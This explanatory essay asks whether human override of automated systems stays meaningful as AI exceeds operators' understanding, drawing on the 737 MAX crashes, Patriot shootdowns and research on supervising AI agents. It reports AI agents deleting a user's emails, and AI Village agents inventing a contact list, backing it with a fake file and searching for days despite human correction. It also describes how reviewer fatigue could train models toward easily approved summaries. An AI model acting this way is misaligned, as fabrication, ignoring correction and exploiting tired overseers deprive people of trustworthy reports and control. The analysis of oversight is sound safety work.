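# Whether human override stays meaningful as AI exceeds its operators' understanding

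## What the 737 MAX relied on its pilots to do

Human override is a person's act of stopping, reversing or replacing what an automated system is doing. A driver overrides cruise control by braking, and a factory worker overrides a machine by hitting the emergency stop. Many plans for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also include human override. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. The people who deploy one usually want an operator who can refuse an action or halt the work. An operator is the person who runs or supervises an automated system while it works, and a backstop is an operator who serves as the last safeguard.

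Human override is meaningful when the operator can notice a problem, judge it, act in time and change the outcome. Each of these conditions gets harder to meet as AI systems take on work that their operators do not fully understand. Engineers, researchers and lawyers disagree about how much harder, and about what to do instead. Aviation has decades of experience with people supervising machines, and the 737 MAX shows what can happen when a design relies on pilots as a backstop.

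Boeing's 737 MAX entered airline service in May 2017. Two of the planes crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, software acting on a false sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had foreseen that the software might act when it should not, and the company's safety assessment relied on pilots to correct the problem.

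### Stabilizer trim and MCAS

An airliner's tail carries a small horizontal wing, the stabilizer, with hinged panels called elevators along its rear edge. The pilot moves the elevators by pushing or pulling the control column, which lowers or raises the nose. The stabilizer also pivots, through about 17 degrees on the 737 MAX, and setting its angle is called trimming. In a well-trimmed aircraft, the pilot can let go of the column and the nose stays where it is. Otherwise the pilot has to keep pulling or pushing, and the worse the trim, the more force this takes.

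Pilots of the MAX have two ways to move the stabilizer, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on the first crash. They can use thumb switches on each control wheel, which drive an electric motor, or turn the trim wheels beside their seats by hand. Automatic systems drive the same motor. Two cutout switches behind the thrust levers cut power to the motor, after which only the hand wheels work. The "runaway stabilizer" procedure, which covers a stabilizer that keeps moving without a command, relies on those switches.

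The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose further up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer without a pilot's command. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how it worked. MCAS operated only in manual flight with the wing flaps fully retracted. When the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, it trimmed the nose down, and when the angle fell again, it moved the stabilizer back. On the flights that went wrong, the first nose-down movement lasted nine or ten seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the thumb switches. Doing so reset the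 system, and if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

The cycle ends by itself when the sensor reads correctly, because lowering the nose lowers the angle, but not when the sensor reads far too high. The aircraft has a sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, switching sides from flight to flight. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) heavily criticized that choice. This House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure report came from an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff.

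Two details made the pilots' job harder than it sounds. KNKT explained that the five-second reset was designed on the assumption that a crew would use the thumb switches to return the aircraft fully to neutral trim. If they stopped short, the next MCAS input started with the aircraft still trimmed nose-down. The second detail was the control column. Pulling it back is a pilot's most natural response to a dropping nose, and on a 737 this normally interrupts any nose-down trimming. Boeing disabled that interruption whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to be able to trim down while the pilot was pulling.

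### Three flights

Three crews met the fault, and one of them landed.

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX left Denpasar for Jakarta with a replacement sensor on its left side that read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the right. The stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started at liftoff and continued until landing about 96 minutes later. The captain's and first officer's displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The captain worked out that his instruments were wrong and handed over control. After the flaps were retracted, the stabilizer began trimming nose-down. The first officer trimmed back, but the nose-down trimming started again a few seconds later. After three rounds, the first officer found the column too heavy to hold. The captain concluded that he had a runaway stabilizer and used the cutout switches to cut power to the trim motor.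 When he later restored power, the trimming resumed almost at once, so he cut it again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

Sources disagree about who diagnosed the problem. An off-duty pilot was riding in the cockpit's spare seat, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure credited that pilot with recognising the problem and telling the crew what to do. KNKT reported that the off-duty pilot warned that the aircraft was diving and the captain worked out the rest. If the House committee is right, the rescue depended on a third pilot, whom most flights do not carry.

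The captain never found the cause. In his report to the airline, he suspected that an older function, the speed trim system, was running the wrong way because of the airspeed disagreement. The override still worked because the cutout switches disconnect the motor no matter which system is commanding it. So a person can sometimes override a machine without understanding it, if they recognise the symptom and have a switch that works whatever the cause. The misunderstanding led to problems afterwards, when the captain listed the instrument warnings in the maintenance log but left out the moving stabilizer and the use of the switches. An engineer in Jakarta cleaned out the air-pressure system and released the aircraft with the bad sensor still on it.

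The next morning the same aircraft took off as Lion Air Flight 610, with a new crew and the same alerts. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed up, and about five seconds later MCAS trimmed down again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and MCAS does not operate with the flaps extended. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS resumed its nose-down inputs, making more than 20 in six minutes by the NTSB's count. The crew countered each one with the thumb switches, though they did not fully counter the last few.

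KNKT found that the captain kept control of the altitude as long as he held the trim above 5 units on the cockpit scale. After he handed over to the first officer, one MCAS input took the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. By the end, the pull on the column had reached 103 pounds. Certification rules allow 75 pounds for a brief two-handed effort in the tests they prescribe. KNKT also criticised the first officer for being slow to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, a weakness that training records had already noted. All 189 people on board died. It is hard to call the crew inattentive, because they noticed and countered each MCAS input, but MCAS kept activating.

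Pilots knew more about the fault by the time of the second crash. On 7 November 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued an emergency directive that described the signs of the fault and told crews to move the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there. Regulators elsewhere, including Ethiopia's, had pilots receive written instructions from Boeing but no formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

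Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after liftoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees more than the right's. The stick shaker went off, and after the flaps came in, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain countered part of that input. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. He countered the second input in full, but the rest of the first remained. The crew discussed the cutout switches and used them.

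That stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer where it was, so the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and the pilots had to keep pulling to hold it level. The crew reported that trimming by hand was not working, probably because fast air over a badly trimmed tail can make the trim wheel too hard for a person to turn. Thirty-two seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric nose-up inputs, so the motor very likely had power again. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed down once more and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died.

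In comments filed in March 2022 and quoted by Aviation Week, US investigators held that appropriate crew management under the procedures of the time would have let the crew regain control. They may well be right that the aircraft was recoverable, but that doesn't show how often an ordinary crew would recover it with the stick shaker rattling and the instruments disagreeing.

### What Boeing had assumed

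Before an airliner enters service its manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and rates the severity of each as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating matters because it sets how much protection the design must have. Boeing did consider the possibility that MCAS would trim the nose down to its full extent for no good reason. For normal flight it rated this "major", meaning a remote event that might reduce the crew's control, remove some redundancy or add to their workload. Boeing told the NTSB that it had made these four assumptions, among others, in the assessment:

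- Pilots readily recognise an input they did not command, and can counteract it by moving the controls in the usual way, without a special procedure.
- Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight condition.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they know by heart, and so remove or limit the failure.

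None of this was peculiar to the MAX. Boeing used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. But all four are claims about people, and on the MAX they did the work of hardware. Because pilots would step in, the failure was only "major". Because it was not rated more severely, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted, the assessment did not call for redundancy such as a second sensor. The pilots were the redundancy. (Boeing later added layers of protection to the software itself.)

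Boeing did test its assumptions with pilots in a flight simulator. Engineers moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column get heavier and watched the nose go down. But the test was flawed because it did not simulate any particular cause of the unwanted MCAS action. Boeing said it wanted to study the response whatever the cause.

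The cause matters on a real aircraft because the same false angle of attack feeds other systems. It sets off the stick shaker and corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side, which triggers warnings about both. Pilots in the simulator had one strange symptom to explain, while pilots on the three flights had several, most of which pointed towards unreliable airspeed or a stall. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how multiple alerts affect a pilot's response, and recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider those effects. It also found that the two accident crews had no tools to help them identify the most effective action.

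The cockpit could have given the pilots more help. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a central display that reports faults and helps crews prioritize them. The FAA let Boeing leave it off the MAX on grounds of cost and practicality. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed was supposed to be standard, but a software error made it work only with an optional indicator that Lion Air had not bought. KNKT thought the previous crew would most likely have logged the alert had it appeared, which would have led the engineer to the sensor.

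In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim, another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot might fight the inputs and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", much as happened on Flight 610. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single one. Indonesian investigators later tested repeated activation in a simulator and found that after two activations that the pilot did not counter, the column was too heavy to move.

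### Four seconds and ten seconds

FAA guidance assumes that pilots will recognise a runaway stabilizer and complete the response within four seconds, apparently one to recognise it and three to react. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the MAX's certification could find no studies supporting this guidance, and noted that pilots may take much longer in real accidents.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found Boeing's own figures in internal documents. In November 2012 an engineer wrote up a simulator session in which two pilots had faced a runaway stabilizer during a steadily tightening turn. One, helped by good teamwork, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch, too late to stop the aircraft from overspeeding, and found the result "catastrophic", the category for failures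 likely to kill people and destroy the aircraft.

Those figures support less than some retellings suggest. Only two pilots were tested, the manoeuvre was demanding, and Boeing's documents give four seconds as the typical reaction time and ten seconds as a slow one. The session also took place before Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016. Still, it showed that a professional test pilot could miss the window, even in a simulator without the stick shaker or the false readings. The four-second result was rated "hazardous", one step worse than the "major" rating Boeing settled on for normal flight. Even that "hazardous" rating depended, in Boeing's wording, on teamwork and "pilot training to recognize the runaway".

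The engineer who wrote up the session rightly asked whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make pilots react quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would still be too slow. But Boeing aimed to spare pilots of the previous 737 any simulator training, and had agreed to cut the price of each Southwest Airlines aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. In March 2016, Boeing also obtained the FAA's approval to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

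The ten-second result then appeared in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Committee staff found no sign that anyone had reported it to the FAA, which Boeing was not legally required to do. The programme's chief engineer, who had approved the 2016 redesign, told the staff in 2020 that he had learned of the result only while preparing for his interview with them.

None of the crews came close to reacting within four seconds. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain first trimmed against the stabilizer about 12 seconds after it had started to move, and the crew used the cutout switches later still. The crew that saved its aircraft went through several inputs before cutting power to the stabilizer. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, told the press that the crews in the two crashes had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed, according to Aerospace America's *Testing must gauge pilot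 responses to flight deck alerts* (2019). The NTSB's finding also covered the flight that landed, where the crew overrode the system successfully but not in the way Boeing had counted on.

### The question for AI

Designers of automated systems distinguish between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, as when a coding agent proposes a change and waits for an engineer to accept it. A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can intervene. MCAS put the pilots on the loop, and before the first crash most of them did not know the system existed. An AI agent that works unattended for hours also puts its operator on the loop, because approving each step would use up much of the time the agent saves.

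The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks that could not be automated, including taking over when the machine fails. The automation also deprives people of the practice they would need to take over well.

On the MAX the gap in understanding was narrow. MCAS was one function with a handful of inputs, and pilots could have learned from a page or two what it did and how to stop it. There may be no such page for an AI agent. Its developers often cannot explain in full why it took a particular step, and at some tasks it may be more capable than the person watching. The Denpasar flight gives some hope, because the captain stopped a machine he had misunderstood. He had a symptom he could recognise and a switch that worked whatever the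 cause. Flight 302 is less encouraging, because its crew knew about the fault and used the right switch, but the switch did not undo what MCAS had already done.

The question for AI is whether training, tools and better design can keep override meaningful for a person supervising a system they cannot fully understand. If these measures fail, the final safeguard has to be something other than that person.

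## The view that override fails once automation outruns its operator

Some people who study automation think an operator should not be the final safeguard. In their view, override fails for reasons that better operators would not fix. Overriding a system takes several steps in sequence, automation makes each step harder, and an emergency tends to make them all hard at once.

Designers add to the difficulty by how they divide the work between human and machine. In Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, Igor Cherepinsky, director of autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, admitted that designers who don't know how to automate something "just hand the control back to the human being", even when that person may have no chance of succeeding. Bainbridge made much the same complaint in 1983.

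### Five steps

An override has five steps. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it well enough to pick a remedy, decide to intervene, and act. Then the action has to take effect, which depends on the machine. The crew of Flight 302 completed the first four steps, but the fifth failed because the cutout switches stopped the trim motor and left the stabilizer where MCAS had put it.

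An operator who usually succeeds at each step of an override can still often fail to complete it. Suppose a person manages each of the first four steps 90% of the time, and the steps are independent. The chance of managing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A fifth step with the same success rate lowers it to about 59%. For the four human steps to succeed together 90% of the time, each would have to succeed more than 97% of the time.

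The steps are not independent, because one cause can disrupt several of them. Stress can make a person miss a warning, misread it and then fumble the response. A false display causes less obvious errors, because the operator sees the wrong information, diagnoses the wrong fault and then makes a decision that would be sensible if the diagnosis were correct.

Shared causes can raise the result above 66%. If the display misleads the operator in one emergency out of five, each step might succeed 98% of the time with a good display and 58% with a false one, which still averages 90%. All four steps then succeed in 92% of the emergencies with a good display and 11% of those with a false one, or 76% overall. But the failures are concentrated in the emergencies with a false display. On the MAX, the false sensor reading that set off MCAS also set off the misleading alerts, so the crews never faced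 this fault with good instruments. Boeing's simulator pilots did, and their performance was a poor guide to what would happen in flight.

### Speed, opacity and superior competence

Automation can outrun its operator by being too fast, too hard to see into, or better at the task. These conditions break different steps.

Speed mostly interferes with the later steps of an override. An operator may see the problem, understand it and still act too late, like the test pilot in Boeing's 2012 simulator session who took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switch. AI agents can do lasting damage at least as quickly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, mention an alignment director at Meta who watched an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw delete her emails. She had noticed the problem and hardly needed to diagnose it, but she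 still had to stop the agent before the emails were gone.

When operators can't see how a system works, they can't carry out the steps that come before an override, such as diagnosing the fault. Before the first 737 MAX crash, most pilots could not have diagnosed an MCAS fault because they had never heard of MCAS.

The AI example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a convincing name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. People repeatedly told the agents that there was no list, but the agents kept searching for four days, spending more than eight hours each, before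 a person ended the search.

The people had correctly identified the error, but they seem to have missed that it was stored in a shared file and in the agents' memory, which a chat message did not change. Reid and colleagues think a readable record of file changes, with the origin of each file, would have exposed the problem. The stakes were low, and a person eventually stopped the search. A similar error in a payment system or a hospital's records would be more serious.

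When automation is more competent than its operator, the operator can no longer soundly decide whether to override it. Support for this third condition has to come from somewhere other than the 737 MAX, because MCAS was not more competent than its pilots. The captain who flew out of Denpasar could tell that his instruments were wrong, but MCAS had no way to detect this.

Override can fail partly because a reviewer who knows less than the system may object to more correct decisions than wrong ones. In an invented example, an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 wrong. The reviewer catches 12 of the errors but also objects to one in ten of the 980 correct decisions, so 98 of the 110 objections are mistaken. If every objection counts as a veto, the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 106. A reviewer who learns this from experience will sensibly stop objecting, which leaves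 all 20 errors in place. A reviewer who knows something the system does not could do far better, but the example shows why a person can fail at the decision despite having plenty of time and a clear view.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, drew on research about people who have to check algorithms that predict better than they do. Bainbridge had called such monitoring an "impossible task". If an organisation installs a machine because it outperforms people, it cannot also expect a person to judge reliably when the machine has gone wrong.

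Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a "capability-control gap" between what AI systems can bring about and the ability of people and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They argue that even systems that don't outperform people at everything can outgrow control if organisations deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. They concede that neither side of the gap has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap does not by itself mean control has become inadequate. The concept frames the problem but provides no evidence that override is failing.

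### The Patriot shootdowns

Unlike the first MAX crews, the soldiers who operated the US Army's Patriot air defence system in Iraq knew they were in charge of an automated weapon. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In 2003 Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

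The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar marked the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because its equipment had lost power without warning the Tornado's crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider airspace.

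The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. The British board of inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Accounts differ on who fired. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile, while Breaking Defense reported that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. The ministry's version is arguably more worrying for anyone who relies on human approval, because it means a person made the decision to fire and still didn't stop the machine's mistake.

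Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. A battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor struck a US Navy F-18.

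One false track had misled the officer about what was there, what it was and what to do. The new safeguard then made matters worse, because lifting it was the same as giving the order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Hawley concluded that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". US policy required "positive human control" over automated weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console. Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 working paper. By 2017 he was no longer sure what adequate training for this kind of supervision would be, because people are bad at staying alert through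 long uneventful stretches.

Hawley had traced the causes further back in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of how the Army had handled the human side of the system. Designers expected operators to deal with whatever the software could not, but gave little attention to what those tasks were or whether anyone could do them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the Army did not build this into its training. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise counts the shootdowns among accidents that grew out of how armed forces buy and develop software.

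US Patriot units fired on 11 targets, two of which (18%) were friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, estimated from some 41,000 coalition flights and up to 62 Patriot units that the system could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make failures extremely rare. Neither figure measures how well override worked, because most of those observations called for no intervention, and the 11 targets don't include any wrongful launch that a crew stopped in time.

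The Defense Science Board also blamed faulty identification equipment and poor links between units. It wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to make that possible.

### More agents than anyone can watch

A Patriot crew had long periods of quiet and then a minute of panic, whereas a person supervising many AI agents may face a constant stream of requests. Reid and colleagues, in a report for the Australian government, use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and in greater volume than their overseers can review. They say the load grows with every agent added.

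Proponents of this view describe several ways human review deteriorates once automation outruns its operator. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Another is approval fatigue, declining attention after many routine approval requests. Reviewers may also disengage altogether, and in time they lose the skills needed to judge the work.

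A small number of agents can saturate a human reviewer. If 20 agents each ask for approval once every three minutes, one reviewer faces 400 requests an hour and has nine seconds for each. Nothing may go wrong for weeks, and the organisation will still have a complete record of human approvals. Reid and colleagues point out that saturation can set in well before any failure reveals it.

Giving operators more time would not solve everything, because the reasoning behind a decision may be scattered across several agents and the messages between them. No single log then shows why the system did what it did. This has been called "oversight illegibility", and it is the opacity problem at the scale of a whole system.

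Their account is an analytical framework, so it does not establish how often saturation happens. They think an organisation can counter it by capping each reviewer's load, pausing agents when the queue grows, sending only risky or irreversible actions to a person, and inserting known errors into the stream to test reviewers. The last seems the most valuable, because the organisation would then measure how well reviewers catch errors instead of assuming it.

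### When the rule makes things worse

Green went further, arguing that a rule requiring human oversight may do harm if people cannot do the oversight it assigns them. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. These policies let an agency use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it, but the evidence suggests that people cannot do this well. In his account, an agency can therefore meet the condition while the algorithm's faults remain. The overseer's presence then makes a flawed system look acceptable and helps agencies and vendors avoid answering for the harm.

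Boeing's safety assessment worked in a similar way, because relying on the pilots made a single sensor look acceptable.

Working conditions make the overseer's task even harder. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's example of the people who oversee Google's algorithms for banning Gmail accounts. They have many cases and a tight schedule, and may not be good at judging such decisions anyway.

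The first half of Green's argument is easier to test than the second, because researchers can measure whether reviewers catch errors but can't observe how many agencies would have adopted the same algorithms without the reassurance of a human overseer. Some surely would have, and in those cases a weak check may have been better than none. Even so, the pattern he described has spread. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government, in both the White House's policy framework and new state legislation.

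Green would still let agencies rely on human overseers, but he wanted the agencies to bear the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

### Unreliable, but not impossible

The main reply to this view is that people do override machines successfully. The crew flying out of Denpasar stopped MCAS despite misdiagnosing the problem, and a chain that works 66% of the time still prevents about two accidents in three. By this argument, the evidence shows that override is unreliable but doesn't show that it is impossible.

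The reply is right, and the claim that override simply fails is too strong. None of the cases shows that people cannot override the automation. The three MAX flights are too few to estimate a success rate from, and accident records leave out most of the occasions when someone intervened and no accident followed.

But a weaker claim still holds, which is that override can become too unreliable for a design that depends on the operator as a backstop. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in 100,000 flights. If crews correct it 99% of the time, it causes one accident in 10 million flights. If they correct it 66% of the time, it causes one in about 290,000, which is 34 times as many. The crews in the second case still save most of the aircraft. The designer made the error by counting on 99% and leaving out other protection because of it.

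How far the reply applies to AI depends on which condition makes override fail. Speed and opacity depend partly on design, and a developer can slow an agent down or make its work easier to follow. Hawley himself pointed to air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as places where people stay reliable in complex and unpredictable work, though he did not think Patriot units had reached that standard. Superior competence is harder to remove, since it is usually the reason for using the system.

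## The view that override can be made to work through design and training

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, think the 737 MAX crashes show that Boeing designed the pilots' role badly. Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS without telling them it existed, and tested them without the alerts they would face in flight. It could have told them about the system and tested them under more realistic conditions, so the crashes do not prove that people are useless as safeguards.

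People who hold this view accept much of the evidence against override. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body, warns that people can't make up for an AI system's limits when they have lost track of what it is doing. HFES's *AI Guardrails for Human Use* recommends showing operators in real time what the system is doing, giving it a safe state to fall back to, and testing the person and the AI together.

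### The NTSB's seven recommendations

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The most urgent was that Boeing redo every MAX safety assessment that assumed an immediate and correct pilot response, counting all the alerts a fault could set off. Where pilots might respond differently, Boeing should change the design, the procedures or the training to make wrong responses less likely and less harmful. The NTSB wanted other manufacturers to do the same for all US-certified airliners, and asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, whose standards were similar.

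In two of its recommendations, the NTSB said the FAA should develop sound ways to check assumptions about pilots and then write them into its rules and guidance. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but certification did not require manufacturers to use them.

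In the remaining two recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to set standards for displays that show a crew which action to take first, and then to require such displays. It cited Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. Unlike the MAX, the A330 had a central display for fault messages, but French investigators concluded that the messages, appearing one after another, still did not let the crew diagnose the problem quickly.

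### What the law and the guidance changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, a manufacturer seeking to certify an airliner must show that it used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. The manufacturer must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or another technical method, and consider scientific consensus. But this requirement takes effect only after the FAA issues separate regulations, so the act did not by itself end the four-second assumption.

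Congress also acted to limit commercial pressure. A manufacturer may not offer buyers financial incentives tied to pilot training, as Boeing did with Southwest, until the FAA has settled the training requirements for a new airliner. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the FAA has since required its evaluations of training needs to include airline pilots of varying experience, from US and foreign carriers. This matters because a manufacturer's test pilots are a poor guide to how a tired first officer will perform.

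The rules on alerts have more force. Since 27 December 2022 the FAA may not certify a new airliner design unless its alerting system separates warnings from less urgent messages and helps the crew decide what to do first. Designs submitted before the act are exempt, but the MAX has its own timetable. One year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, a longer version, newly built MAX aircraft will need approved safety enhancements, and after three years every MAX in service will need them. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Still Making Boeing 737 MAX Jump Through Safety Hoops*, these are an additional, "synthetic" angle-of-attack system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. The shut-off would let a crew in the position of the Lion Air pilots silence the stick shaker.

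The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) replaced guidance from 1988 on how to assess failures. If a manufacturer's safety case depends on the crew, the manufacturer should now verify that the aircraft gives the expected indications, that crews will recognise them, and that crews can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. The manufacturer should also work out what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. The FAA still lets manufacturers count a crew's response when rating a failure's severity, but such a response "should not be used in lieu of appropriate system design". Boeing's reliance on a single sensor would have been hard to defend under that wording.

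The guidance is voluntary, though, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error. If specialists judge that a crew will recognise the indications and that the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may assume the corrective action will be carried out. The manufacturer could therefore treat a crew that succeeds 90% of the time the same as one that succeeds 99% of the time.

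Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, searched the scientific literature for the FAA and found no publication that officials who evaluate new aircraft could use as ready guidance. A response time measured in one situation is a poor guide to response times in another. They listed how to check manufacturers' assumptions about response times and error rates among the unsolved problems, more than four years after the NTSB had asked for methods to do so.

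Even a good method can fail if an interested party influences the test. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the MAX's recertification after the crashes, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### How supervising an agent wears people down

A pilot can at least study a finished aircraft. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current AI agents put their supervisors in a worse position because "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the work of supervising weakens the abilities it requires.

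Supervising an agent is hard partly because the person who assigns the task and wants the result must also grant permissions, check the work and foresee the consequences of each step. The agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and file changes faster than anyone can read them. To judge a single request properly, the person has to remember the goal, the current plan, what the agent has already done and what the next step might affect, and interfaces do little to help them keep track.

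So people take shortcuts. Experienced developers assume that an agent's plan accurately describes what it will do, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These habits persist because they save time and are usually harmless.

Over time the person also loses practice, as Bainbridge warned. Someone who no longer writes code becomes worse at spotting bad code, and a newcomer may never learn. The evidence that this happens with AI agents is limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own accounts of drifting attention, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model. Neither shows how many more errors a supervisor misses after a year of working with agents.

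Mitchell and colleagues' most original worry concerns training. Developers use people's approval as a signal of success when they improve their models. A tired reviewer tends to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will produce more such summaries, and the next reviewer will find it even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as something that could arise without anyone intending it, but they don't demonstrate it in a deployed product.

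### Friction, displays, rotation and practice

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* divides its remedies between the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them.

Developers can add friction at important points in the review. An interface might prompt reviewers to record their own view before it shows the agent's recommendation, or to say what evidence would change their mind. Before a consequential step, it might offer several options instead of a single "approve" button.

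Better displays can help a person regain a sense of what is going on. For example, an agent could present all the related changes together once it has finished a logical unit of work and software has checked whatever needs no human judgement. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a version of this in *Trustworthy agents in practice*. It found that users of its agents sometimes tune out repeated requests, so its Plan Mode shows the whole plan for approval before the agent starts. This helps only if people reject bad plans more readily than bad single commands, and if the agent then follows the plan.

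Organisations can limit how long one person supervises, share long tasks across shifts, and rotate staff between work with and without AI. They can have staff regularly do the underlying task unaided, much as airlines might have pilots fly by hand. They can also stop rewarding reviewers for sheer output. To check whether these measures work, an organisation can plant known errors or watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is workplace surveillance, that managers could use it for other purposes, and that people may start working to score well on the metric.

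*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, so it tests none of these remedies itself. Most come from research on other kinds of automation, and the evidence for them is uneven. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, review some of it:

- Making people think about a case before they decide seems to reduce the pull of the machine's answer, though only partly, and people like the system less.
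- Training that exposes people to a system's errors can make them better at spotting those errors later.
- On some tasks, people and software together decide more accurately when the software narrows the choice to a few answers that very probably include the right one.

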